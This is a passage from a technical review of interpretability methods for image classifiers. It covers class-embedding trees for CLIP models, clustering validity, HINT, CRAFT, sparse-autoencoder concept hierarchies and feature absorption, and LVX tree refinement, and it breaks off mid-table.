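People found the trees persuasive. In one survey, participants classified badly blurred pictures with the help of two conflicting predictions, one explained by a tree and the other by a heatmap of important pixels. They agreed with the tree's prediction in 312 of 600 responses, although the tree and its rival were each right for only 30% of the pictures. Wan and colleagues count this as a gain in trust. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, it is evidence of plausibility, and it is slightly worrying because the tree's predictions were usually wrong.

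### A tree from the embeddings of each class

Schwalbe and colleagues built trees for vision-language models such as CLIP, which use separate encoders to place images and text in a shared embedding space. These models can classify a photograph without a trained head by finding the class whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the two.

Schwalbe and colleagues represent each class as one point by averaging the embeddings of its training images, of written descriptions of it, or of both. They merge the most similar points by agglomerative clustering and give each new parent the average of its children's embeddings, rescaled to length 1. To name the parents, they run descriptions of WordNet's nouns and adjectives through the text encoder, then assign each parent a different WordNet entry, minimizing the total distance between parents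 and names.

A new photograph starts at the root and moves at each step to the child with the most similar embedding. This descent can go wrong even when the ordinary method is right. Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions and each is fully described by its angle. Cat is at 0°, horse at 40°, truck at 85° and ship at 95°. Clustering merges truck with ship, giving a parent at 90°, and cat with horse, giving a parent at 20°.

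Suppose the network represents a photograph of a horse at 57°. The nearest class is horse, 17° away, and truck is 28° away, so ordinary classification labels the photograph correctly. At the root of the tree, however, the vehicles' parent is 33° away and the animals' parent is 37° away, so the tree sends the photograph to the vehicle branch and classifies it as a truck. The horse class lies at the edge of the animal group, so an unusual horse can be closer to the centre of another group than to the centre of its own.

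Schwalbe and colleagues limit such errors by stopping the descent early. At each node, they set a similarity cut-off that only about 1% of the training images' similarities fall below. If the photograph's similarity to the best-matching child is below the cut-off, the descent stops and returns the current category. In the example, the descent for the horse might stop at the root, which is uninformative but not false.

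#### The faithfulness ratio

To measure how well a tree matches the model, Schwalbe and colleagues follow Wan and colleagues in dividing one accuracy by another:

faithfulness ratio = accuracy of descending the tree / accuracy of ordinary classification

If ordinary classification gets 80 of 100 photographs right and the tree gets 60 right, the ratio is 75%. The ratio compares only totals, so two methods that each get 80 photographs right have a ratio of 100% even if they fail on different photographs and therefore disagree on 40 of them.

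The tree's depth also affects how informative the ratio is. A tree that attaches every class directly to the root makes the same comparisons as the ordinary method, so it always scores 100% but shows nothing about how the classes are organised. A low ratio is therefore stronger evidence against a tree than a high ratio is for it.

Schwalbe and colleagues tested 13 models: nine versions of CLIP, two of SigLIP, and one each of ALIGN and FLAVA. They used four datasets, including CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. With three ways of representing the classes (images, text or both), this made 156 experiments. The averages were:

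| Dataset | Classes | Maximum depth of tree | Ordinary accuracy | Tree accuracy | Faithfulness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.3 | 86.6% | 82% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20.7 | 63% | 35% | 55% |
| CUB | 200 | 25.0 | 49% | 22% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 51 | 67.5% | 18% | 26% |

The ratio falls steeply as the number of classes grows, partly because the trees are lopsided. A balanced binary tree could hold 1,000 classes in 10 levels, but the ImageNet trees reached a depth of 51 on average. Even if every decision were right 97% of the time, a path of 51 decisions would lead to the right class only about 21% of the time.

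A typical error on ImageNet is a wrong choice between broad categories, rather than a confusion between close relatives at the bottom of the tree. Schwalbe and colleagues also measured how much of the correct path each photograph covered before its first wrong turn, and the average on ImageNet was 39%. Since 18% of the photographs covered the whole path, the rest covered about a quarter of it on average.

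On the three larger datasets, early stopping returned categories closer to the last correct node on the path. But it made no significant difference when Schwalbe and colleagues measured the distance to the right answer in SUMO, a human-written ontology (a formal catalogue of concepts). On ImageNet, the average distance was 4.4 steps with early stopping and 4.0 without it.

#### Image trees and text trees

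Trees built from images were much more faithful than trees built from text. Averaged over all models and datasets, the faithfulness ratio was 63% for image trees and 39% for text trees. On ImageNet, the figures were 38.4% and 5.6%. Classifying ImageNet photographs directly with the text embeddings gave the correct answer 62.7% of the time, but descending the text tree did so only 3.3% of the time.

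Trees built from text were more plausible, meaning closer to human ontologies. To measure this, Schwalbe and colleagues match each inner node to the narrowest category in the ontology that covers all the classes below the node. A link between two nodes scores 1 if the child's category is at most two steps below the parent's, less if it is further down, and 0 if the ontology has no path down from the parent's category to the child's. The tree's score is the average over its links. The advantage of text was statistically significant but small, at 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the bird species, image trees scored higher than text trees against an ontology called Yago, at 0.871 compared with 0.824.

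Across the 156 experiments, more faithful trees tended to be less plausible. The correlation between the two scores was −0.63 with SUMO, −0.61 with Yago and −0.18 with OpenCyc, a third ontology. Ordinary accuracy was also negatively correlated with plausibility. Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that there is a consistent trade-off between telling classes apart and arranging them as people would.

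That conclusion seems too strong. The correlations pool all four datasets, and CIFAR-10 has both the highest faithfulness ratios and the lowest plausibility scores, so differences between datasets may explain some of the effect. On CIFAR-100, trees built from both images and text had the highest faithfulness ratio (66.4%) and were almost as plausible as text trees (0.752 against 0.757 with Yago). The appendix includes another plausibility score, based on how far each parent is from the narrowest category that covers its children. With Yago, that score correlated positively with faithfulness (0.51).

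Comparing the trees directly casts more doubt on the idea that a model has a single hierarchy. Schwalbe and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn a model's image tree into its text tree, then divided by the number needed to delete the image tree and build the text tree from nothing. Each model's average was between 0.56 and 0.65. Two random trees with 1,000 classes score about 0.54, and smaller random trees score lower. A model's two trees for the same classes therefore have no more in common than random trees do.

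Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that a "faithfulness gap" remains between their trees and the models' behaviour. They suggest representing each concept by a distribution of embeddings instead of a single point, and removing the influence of image backgrounds.

### Whether the hierarchy was learned or there to begin with

In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) used untrained networks to test whether a tree's agreement with WordNet shows that training taught the network about animals and vehicles. They represented each WordNet category by the average of all its ImageNet pictures. They then counted how often a category was more similar to categories on other branches than to its own subcategories. As a control, they repeated the count with the hierarchy shuffled.

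| Representation of the images | Violations of WordNet's order | Violations with the hierarchy shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| CLIP encoder before training | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| CLIP encoder after training | 2.95% | 32.9% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Raw pixels already matched much of WordNet's order, presumably because related things tend to look alike and appear in similar places. An encoder with random weights kept most of that order. Training improved the match a great deal, but partial agreement with WordNet is evidence of learning only if an untrained network agrees less. Text embeddings, by contrast, violated the order far more often before training and approximately matched it only afterwards.

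The low figure for trained CLIP is consistent with the poor results for image trees. Nguyen and colleagues check whether the embeddings fit WordNet's existing tree, whereas clustering has to find a tree from the embeddings alone. Even if embeddings place nearly all animals closer to one another than to vehicles, the order of hundreds of smaller merges can depend on slight differences in distance.

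### Clustering always produces a tree

Hierarchical clustering also produces a tree when the data have no hierarchy. Three equally distant classes have no natural grouping, but the algorithm has to merge two of them first, and a tiny change in the data decides which two. Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, explain that *N* points always end up in a single tree after *N* − 1 merges. The groups also depend heavily on how one measures distance between points and between groups. *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* (2019) warns that such a tree does not establish that the data form nested groups.

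Statisticians have developed tests for whether a split reflects real subgroups. In one, Kimes and colleagues fit a single Gaussian distribution to the points below a node, which assumes that the points form one cloud with no subgroups. They draw 1,000 artificial datasets from that distribution and cluster each one the same way as the real data. They accept the split only if the real groups are more distinct than nearly all of the artificial ones. They test splits from the root down and stop following a branch once a split fails.

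This test would be hard to apply directly to a tree of class averages. Kimes and colleagues used a minimum of ten points per node in their simulations, and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the same minimum would allow a test only at the root. One could instead cluster the embeddings of individual images, which would also show whether the classes overlap.

*Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) takes another approach, based on the idea that real groups should reappear after a slight disturbance to the procedure. Schwalbe and colleagues similarly report that changing the class images at most swapped a node's nearest and second-nearest siblings in their trees. This suggests that the trees don't depend much on which images are averaged, but a stable tree can still depend on the choice of distance.

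### Names that come afterwards

Even if the groups are real, the names can be wrong. In one of Schwalbe and colleagues' examples, a SigLIP model's image tree puts bird and deer under a parent called "avifaunal", which means "relating to the birds of a region". The model may really group the two, perhaps because both appear in front of trees and grass, but the name is false for deer.

The naming procedure makes errors like this likely. It always assigns the closest available name, even if that name is far from the node. It also gives each name to only one node, so if "mammal" is the best name for two parents, one of them gets a different name. In an image tree, the nodes come from the image encoder while the names come from the text encoder. Schwalbe and colleagues note that CLIP places images and text in separate regions of the shared space, so even a good name may not be very close to its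 node. The plausibility score's formula uses the classes below a node and ignores the node's name, so the score does not catch these errors.

Wan and colleagues name a node after the narrowest WordNet category that covers all its classes, so the parent of dog and cat becomes "mammal". The name therefore fits all the classes, but it may not be the reason the network grouped them. Networks also group classes by many properties that WordNet's nouns leave out. Wan and colleagues give the examples of pencils and wires, which are both cylindrical, and fish and boats, which are both found in water. In *Making decision trees accurate again*, a plain-language account of the work, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) add that they could name only some of the nodes on ImageNet.

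They do, however, test names on classes the network was never trained on. If the root of a CIFAR-10 tree separates animals from vehicles, it should send elephants one way and buses the other. For a large network, 80% to 95% of such images went to the correct side. This is a much better test than checking the name against the classes used to choose it, because a wrong name would probably fail.

The tree sent 88% of seashore pictures, which contain neither animals nor vehicles, to a group that Wan and colleagues describe as vehicles with a blue background, and most ended up as ships. So this part of the tree responds to water or the colour blue as well as to the vehicles it was named for. The tree sent 90% of teddy bear pictures to the animal group, most often to dogs, the furriest class.

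A tree's nodes can also be hard to name because the network is less accurate. Wan and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers with accuracies of 97.62% and 93.64%. The more accurate network's tree separated animals from vehicles, while the other's grouped frog, cat and airplane together. They suggest that more accurate networks have more sensible trees, but a comparison of two networks is weak evidence for this. The comparison shows that a tree from one network should not be used to explain another.

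Other kinds of hierarchy also have naming problems. *CFM* (2026) arranges dictionary features in a hierarchy, but it gave several descendants of the same concept names that were too general.

### Looking for WordNet's levels in the neurons

Taking the hierarchy from WordNet removes the naming problem and leaves only the task of finding where the network represents each category. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) did this in *HINT* for networks trained on ImageNet. The training labels were narrow classes such as "husky" and "Persian cat", and Wang and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to broader categories such as "mammal" and "animal". A neuron here is one channel of a hidden layer, which gives a number for each location in the image.

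HINT first finds the locations that matter most for a category by measuring how strongly a small change at each location would affect the network's output. It then trains a linear classifier to tell the activations at those locations from the activations for other categories and for the background. Finally, it gives each neuron a Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much the neuron adds to the classifier's output when it joins different groups of other neurons. A neuron that helps only in combination with others can therefore still get a high value.

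In VGG-19, an older image classifier, neuron 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore". The categories became easier to read in later layers. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of the classifier for "mammal" rose from 0.04 in an early layer to about 0.8 in a late one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that networks trained only on narrow labels embed the broader hierarchy automatically. Their results support the weaker claim that the broader categories can be read from the activations. Every carnivore is also a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal, so the four classifiers share many positive examples, and it is not surprising that the same neuron helps all of them. A classifier for "mammal" might also just combine the features of many kinds of dog and cat, even if the network has no representation of mammals in general.

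Wang and colleagues checked their classifiers by using them to locate objects in photographs. Using the most important 80% of the neurons in a layer of ResNet-50, the "animal" classifier correctly located 80.2% of the birds in the CUB dataset, compared with 73.7% for the best specialised method they list. This confirms that the classifier finds animals, but it does not show that the network relies on those neurons in its own decisions.

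The classifiers sometimes responded to objects outside their category. The one for "bird" also responded to car wheels, and neuron 199 contributed to both categories. WordNet has no category containing only birds and wheels, so HINT could only reveal this overlap by accident. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HINT can't handle concepts outside the hierarchy it is given, and that it is not effective for anything more specific than the classes at the bottom. It therefore can't identify which properties of a husky the network responds to.

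### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for those properties without a prepared list. They collect the images that the network assigns to a class, including the ones it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. They cut the images into smaller crops, run the crops through the network and store the activations in a table *A*, with one row for each crop. They then factorise the table much as Akash and colleagues' later method does:

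*A* ≈ *U* *W*ᵀ

CRAFT learns both *U* and *W* from the activations and allows no negative entries in either, whereas the later method uses CLIP to fix one table in advance. Each column of *W* is again a pattern representing a concept, and *U* records how much of each pattern every crop contains. If one pattern is (1, 0, 1) and another is (0, 1, 0), a crop with activations (2, 3, 2) contains two units of the first and three of the second.

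CRAFT builds a hierarchy by splitting a concept into sub-concepts. In a network's late layers, different properties of the same class tend to merge, because the network has to group all members of a class together to separate them from other classes. A single late-layer concept for "parachute" might therefore mix several things that an earlier layer represents separately. To separate them, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. One can repeat this for any sub-concept that is still hard to understand.

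Fel and colleagues tested whether people find the sub-concepts more coherent than the original concepts. Participants saw five crops, one of which came from a different concept, and had to pick the odd one out. Machine learning experts succeeded 70.19% of the time with the original concepts and 74.81% with the sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other participants improved from 61.08% to 67.03%, which was statistically significant. Both groups also saw a crop and judged whether it fitted better with the sub-concept or the larger concept. About three quarters of the answers favoured the sub-concept.

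These experiments show that the smaller groups look more uniform to people, but not that the network builds the larger concept out of them. CRAFT selects crops in which the late concept is strong and looks for any patterns they have at an earlier layer. If most crops of husky fur also include some snow, snow can become a sub-concept of fur even if the late concept does not depend on it. Testing for dependence would require removing the earlier pattern and checking whether the late concept weakens. Fel and colleagues test how much the concepts affect the network's output for a class, but not whether a parent concept depends on its sub-concepts.

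The factorisation also has no unique solution, so a different run could produce different concepts. Fel and colleagues report little variation between runs but have no guarantee of this.

### What each route can discover

The two-class husky classifier shows how much the kind of tree matters. Clustering its classes would produce a root with two leaves, "husky" and "beagle", with no nodes for ears or snow. A class hierarchy shows which classes a network treats as similar, but not why. CRAFT could find the snow, because some crops would contain only snow and share an activation pattern.

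An example from Fel and colleagues shows the advantage of starting from the network. A ResNet-50 labeled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT identified the most influential concepts as dirt and what looks like ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. A language model's description of a shovel would probably not include ski pants.

People chose the label "ski pants", however, after looking at the crops. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to label and that this leaves room for confirmation bias. Another person might have chosen "padded fabric" or "white trousers", and each label would lead to a different prediction about which other photographs the network would get wrong.

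An advantage of starting from words is that the method can produce a negative result. A doctor who wants to know whether a network represents the edge of a tumour can put that concept on the list, collect examples and test for it. A tree read out of the network might have no node labelled as the edge, which could mean that the network ignores the edge, that the clustering merged it with something else, or that nobody recognised the node.

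## Do the hierarchies found with sparse autoencoders behave like hierarchies?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also gets its features from the network's own representations, but it covers all classes at once and produces thousands of features in no particular order. To organise them, researchers look for general features that could be parents of more specific ones. If "tennis" is the parent of "tennis racket", then "tennis" should be active whenever "tennis racket" is. SAE features often break this rule, in large part because of how researchers train SAEs.

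### From embeddings to features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an embedding *z* into a list of activations *a*, and a decoder, which uses the activations to rebuild the embedding:

*a* = σ(*W*₁*z* + *b*₁)

*ẑ* = *W*₂*a* + *b*₂

The function σ sets most of the activations to zero. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt embedding *ẑ* is a constant plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training keeps few features active either by penalising large activations or by limiting how many can be active.

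*CFM* divides each image into 196 patches and applies its SAE to each patch instead of the whole image. The SAE's input is a 512-number embedding of the patch from a version of CLIP. Its dictionary has 8,192 features, of which about 12 are active on an average patch.

### From features to a graph

The SAE does not connect its features, so the method in *CFM* draws the links afterwards, based on which features are active together. For every pair of features, it asks how often the possible parent is active when the possible child is active:

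*C*(parent, child) = child's total activation on patches where both are active / child's total activation on all patches

If the result is at least 0.75, the method draws a link.

Suppose "tennis" is active on 1,000 patches, "racket" on 100, and both on 80. If each is equally strong wherever it is active, *C* is 80/100 = 0.80, so "tennis" becomes a parent of "racket". In the other direction *C* is 80/1,000 = 0.08, so "racket" does not become a parent of "tennis". Because *C* is weighted by activation, the first link disappears if the activation of "racket" is 2 on the 80 shared patches and 4 on the other 20, which lowers *C* to 160/240 = 0.67.

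The threshold of 0.75 was chosen by inspecting the resulting hierarchies and taking the lowest value that avoided false children, so human judgement of what looks right influences the graph from the start.

Frequent co-occurrence also does not make one concept more general than another. Cows often stand in fields, so a hierarchy based on co-occurrence in whole images could make "field" a parent of "cow". Using image patches reduces this problem, because a patch in the middle of a cow contains no field. But using patches does not separate kinds from parts, and *CFM* deliberately counts both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" as children of "turtle".

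*CFM* tested the direction of the links by showing GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, example images for 1,000 linked pairs. GPT-5.5 rated both concepts as coherent in 727 pairs and the direction as clear in 376 of these. The graph had the same direction in 300 of the 376, or 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is decent evidence for the clear cases, but they make up little more than a third of the sample.

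### Feature absorption

Keeping few features active conflicts with a hierarchy, in which a specific feature should always come with its parents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call the resulting problem feature absorption. Suppose a network represents tennis and rackets as two directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, and the embedding of a tennis racket contains one unit of each. An SAE can rebuild this embedding exactly in two ways:

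- It can have separate features for "tennis" and "racket", each with an activation of 1. Two features are active, and their activations add up to 2.
- It can have a "racket" feature that points halfway between the two directions, with an activation of 1.41. Only one feature is active.

Training favours the second solution because it is sparser. The "tennis" feature is then active for balls and courts but inactive for rackets, even though a person looking at the examples that activate it most strongly would probably call it "tennis".

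Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only with another, present in 25%. The SAE's version of the broader feature was inactive whenever the narrower one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained the broader feature.

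Chanin and colleagues found the same problem in SAEs for language models. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, one feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. Deleting the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but deleting only the part of it unrelated to the letter S had no significant effect. The model still represented and used the first letter, so the gap was in the SAE's description of the model. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

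A graph based on conditional activation leaves out the worst cases of absorption. If "tennis" is inactive on all 100 racket patches, *C* is zero and the graph has no link between "tennis" and "racket". The graph keeps only the links where absorption was rare enough for *C* to pass the threshold.

Absorption can also be gradual. In the hard form, the parent is inactive when the child is active. In the soft form, both are active, but the parent weakens as the child gets stronger. For example, the parent "tennis" might have activations of 5, 4 and 3 on three photographs where its child "racket" has activations of 1, 2 and 3.

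*SAEBench* (2025) described partial absorption, in which the general feature is only weakly active and other features make up the difference. This was a precedent for the soft form of absorption, which Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) present as a new finding in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues list seven requirements for a hierarchy of general and specific concepts and give a score for each. In the table, *aₚ* and *a꜀* are the activations of a parent and a child.

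| Requirement | What the score measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How similar the images that activate a feature are | Average similarity of all pairs of images, weighted by the product of their activations |
| Abstractness | Whether the child is more specific than the parent | 1 if the parent's interpretability score is lower than the child's, otherwise 0 |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the children of one parent are | Average similarity between the children's mean embeddings |
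| Activation implication | How often an active child has an active parent | P(*aₚ* > 0, given *a꜀* > 0) |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child | P(*aₚ* ≥ *a꜀*, given both are active) |
| Frequent refinement | How often an active parent has an active child | P(at least one *a꜀* > 0, given *aₚ* > 0) |
| Conditional correlation | Whether parent and children get stronger together | Rank correlation of *aₚ* with the largest *a꜀*, on images with an active child |

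On the three tennis photographs, implication and dominance both have the maximum score of 1, while the correlation is −1, so only the correlation detects the soft absorption. In the earlier example with 1,000 "tennis" patches, the refinement score would be just 0.08 if "racket" were the only child.

The abstractness score treats a feature as general if its images are varied, but the images of a meaningless feature are varied too. Grandien and colleagues therefore recommend checking that features are coherent before interpreting the scores for the links between them. But when they applied the abstractness score to a known hierarchy, the ImageNet classes and their categories, 94% of the links had the right order.

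### Six kinds of SAE

Grandien and colleagues compared six designs, each with about 6,140 features:

- TopK SAE, the standard design, keeps the 64 largest activations.
- ActMSAE has to rebuild the embedding several times, first with 64 active features and then with more and more.
- ArchMSAE has to rebuild it with only the first 96 features of the dictionary, then the first 288, and so on up to all of them.
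- EWG-SAE divides the dictionary into groups and penalises activations more heavily in some groups than in others.
- MP-SAE chooses one feature at a time, subtracts its contribution from the embedding and continues with the remainder.
- H-SAE has a hierarchy built in, with 361 parents and 16 children for each.

They trained these SAEs on embeddings from three networks: CLIP, DINOv2 (an image encoder trained without text) and Gemma-4 E2B (a language model that also accepts images). For every SAE except H-SAE, they drew the graphs with the method from *CFM*, but with a stricter threshold of 0.9. They also removed very small groups and features with hundreds of children, which were often active on almost everything. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to draw the graphs and another 500,000 to score them.

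The graphs for CLIP had these sizes, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Features in the graph | Parents | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| ArchMSAE | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| ActMSAE | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

Most of these hierarchies have only two levels, a general feature and its children. The standard TopK SAE already produced sensible groups, with high scores for abstractness and sibling similarity. But its parents and children did not behave consistently, with low scores for dominance, refinement and correlation, even though the threshold had removed the pairs with the most hard absorption. EWG-SAE was no better. ArchMSAE had more consistent activations, but its features were mostly broad, with no clear order from general to specific.

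Whether the graph for MP-SAE is empty depends on how one draws the links. Once MP-SAE has chosen a feature and subtracted it, little is left for similar features to explain, so similar features are rarely active together. When Grandien and colleagues used a different measure of similarity, the graph was no longer empty, but its children were almost always less specific than their parents.

#### The SAE with a deeper hierarchy

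ActMSAE was the only design with many features below the second level on CLIP. It also had the best overall results for activations, and its parent features had an active child more often. Its advantage in depth was smaller on DINOv2, where 16% of its features were at level three or deeper, compared with 12% for the TopK SAE.

Some of this depth seems to come from near-duplicate features. For about 1,700 ActMSAE features on CLIP, more than half of the images that activated either the feature or its closest sibling activated both. The features became clearly more specific from the first level to the second, but not much more specific below that.

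ActMSAE and ArchMSAE are both Matryoshka SAEs. Earlier work reported that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but *HiPACE* (2026) points out that this result concerns whether a feature skips some of the cases it should cover, not whether the dictionary contains a direction for the parent. Grandien and colleagues found that Matryoshka designs reduce hard absorption but still have the soft form. In all the designs, many parents became weaker as their children became stronger.

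#### The SAE with a built-in hierarchy

H-SAE had high refinement scores, and its parents and children activated consistently, because its design ensures both. However, its abstractness score was close to zero, so its children were almost always less specific than their parents. In one example, the parent responded to living rooms and kitchens, but the children had no clear connection to either, and the images for one child had nothing obvious in common.

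Grandien and colleagues attribute this mainly to the poor quality of the child features. This illustrates why consistent activations are not enough, because a rule that activates a meaningless child only alongside its parent fully meets the consistency requirement.

#### Pools and billiards

One ActMSAE hierarchy for CLIP has a general feature for "pool", with child features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look very different, but CLIP learned from images with captions, and English uses "pool" for both swimming pools and a kind of billiards. Grandien and colleagues suggest that the shared word caused the grouping.

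This would be an error in a human-made taxonomy, but it may accurately describe CLIP. The sibling similarity score might not reveal it, since it uses the encoder's own embeddings, where the two kinds of pool may well be close together. Other groups are harder to defend. The children of a parent that mostly responds to birds in the sky included the moon and plants, probably because they appear in similar photographs.

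### Consistency and use

All seven scores use images, embeddings and SAE activations, but not the network's output. They therefore measure whether the hierarchy is consistent, not whether the network's decisions depend on it. For example, retraining the head of the husky classifier would not change any of the scores.

A low score is also not necessarily evidence about the network. If the "tennis" feature is inactive on a photograph of a racket, the network may still represent tennis, as Gemma still represented the first letter of "short". Chanin and colleagues could establish this for Gemma only because they deleted features and measured the effect on the model's answer.

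### Could an untrained network produce the same structure?

Even a consistent hierarchy might reflect the data rather than anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested a related possibility for individual features. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random parameters.

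A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature. Using only that explanation, it then judged whether the words marked in a text were the ones where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding with new random noise every time the word appeared, and scores fell to near chance.

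A random network can produce features that are easy to explain because it still treats the same word in a consistent way. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, *z* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix *R* gives

*Rz* = *a*₁(*Rd*₁) + *a*₂(*Rd*₂)

The directions have changed, but the activations *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the same, so an SAE that recovers them will find structure that was already in the input. Conditional activation depends only on the activations, so every link in a hierarchy would also remain in this idealised case. Real networks contain non-linear steps, and Heap and colleagues found some evidence in small experiments that these can make the structure even sparser.

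The SAEs in this control did pick up some effects of training. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while features in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. The explanation scores did not reflect this difference, so Heap and colleagues called for measures of how abstract a feature is. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes one based on how widely the influences on a feature are spread across the text. When comparing a feature that depends on context with one that depends on a single word, the measure ranked the contextual feature as more abstract in 73–84% of pairs.

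Another way to distinguish trained from random networks is to retrain the SAE from different random starting points and check which features reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did this 96 times for one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. For a GPT-2 with random parameters, the share of stable features was far smaller, although many features still had convincing explanations. This answers part of the worry raised by Heap and colleagues, because repeated runs can detect an effect of training.

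Grandien and colleagues also repeated their training three times and got graphs of similar size. This is weaker evidence of stability, because two graphs can each have 2,000 features but connect different ones. A stricter test would match features between runs, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, and check whether the same links reappear.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network, holding some of its parts at or near their random starting values and training the rest. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and were about equally good for editing the model's behaviour (0.73, compared with 0.72).

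Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four designs, including a Matryoshka SAE, recovered only 7–9% of the features, and almost all of those recovered were among the most common. A specific concept can't be more common than the general concept above it, so an SAE is most likely to get the lower branches of a hierarchy wrong.

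The seven scores for image hierarchies still need to be applied to an untrained encoder. Grandien and colleagues compare several of their scores with random baselines, such as the similarity of randomly chosen images, but these baselines do not show how much structure an untrained network would preserve. It could be a fair amount, since Nguyen and colleagues found that an untrained CLIP image encoder matched much of WordNet's order.

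## Does refinement make the tree describe the network, or only fit it?

When LVX refines an attribute tree, the tree's scores improve. The tree may now describe the network, meaning that what it implies about the network also holds in tests not used to build it. Or it may only fit, scoring well on the criterion used to refine it and perhaps on nothing else. The published results for LVX mostly show fit, because the main faithfulness score uses the same distances as refinement and the other scores don't measure faithfulness.

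### The case for refinement

The language model's draft contains no information about the network, so even crude feedback could improve it. An image search for "sensitive", one of the attributes in the deer example, will probably return pictures mostly unrelated to deer. Few training images will be embedded near them, so refinement will remove the node. More generally, if a network's embeddings do not separate pictures of an attribute from other pictures, the attribute has no distinct region for training images to fall in. Removing it should bring the tree closer to what the network represents.

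The argument is weaker for two attributes that the network confuses. If pictures of pointed and floppy ears are mixed together in the embedding space, photographs of dogs will reach the pointed-ear and floppy-ear nodes about equally often. Neither node will look rare, so the tree may keep a distinction that the network does not make.

A second argument is that different networks end up with different trees. The trees all start from the same language model draft and use the same pool of support images, so the differences must come from the networks or from chance variation in the language model's replies. Refining the draft twice for the same network would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

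Yang and Wang offer some evidence that the differences are meaningful. They compared ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that starts by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels, with DeiT-B, a transformer that can relate distant parts of an image from the start. On 26,928 ImageNet attributes, ConvNeXt-T was more accurate for the Attributes and Substances branches and at deeper levels of the tree, while DeiT-B was more accurate for Environments and at shallower levels. They connect these results to earlier findings that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape.

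This is some of their best evidence, because the earlier findings did not come from LVX. But the connection is rather loose, because the Attributes branch includes many shapes, such as the seal's round head, and an advantage there is not clearly an advantage in texture. Two networks are also too few to separate the effect of architecture from other differences between them.

Yang and Wang took a transformer trained with DINO, a method for training image networks without labels, kept its feature extractor fixed, and trained only a classification head. The resulting classifier was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the same architecture trained with labels (77.0% against 77.9%), but its explanations agreed slightly better with human annotations (26.61 against 25.73 on the scale described below). This result is also encouraging, because the explanations seem to reflect something about the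 embeddings beyond the classifier's accuracy.

### Agreement with human annotations

To test refinement itself, Yang and Wang compared refined trees with the language model's unrefined drafts. They used two scores. MCS, short for maximum common subgraph, measures how much of an image's explanation also appears in an annotated tree for that image:

MCS = 100 × shared nodes / √(nodes in the explanation × nodes in the annotation)

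If the explanation has 6 nodes, the annotation has 8 and they share 3, the score is 300/√48 = 43.3. The other score is MSCD, the average distance between test embeddings and the tree's nodes, where lower values are supposed to mean a more faithful tree. Both scores improved in every comparison:

| Network and dataset | MCS, draft | MCS, refined | MSCD, draft | MSCD, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
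| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 27.73 | 30.24 | −0.645 | −0.971 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 28.09 | 31.09 | −0.822 | −1.329 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 23.18 | 25.10 | −0.432 | −0.574 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 23.44 | 26.90 | −0.698 | −1.170 |

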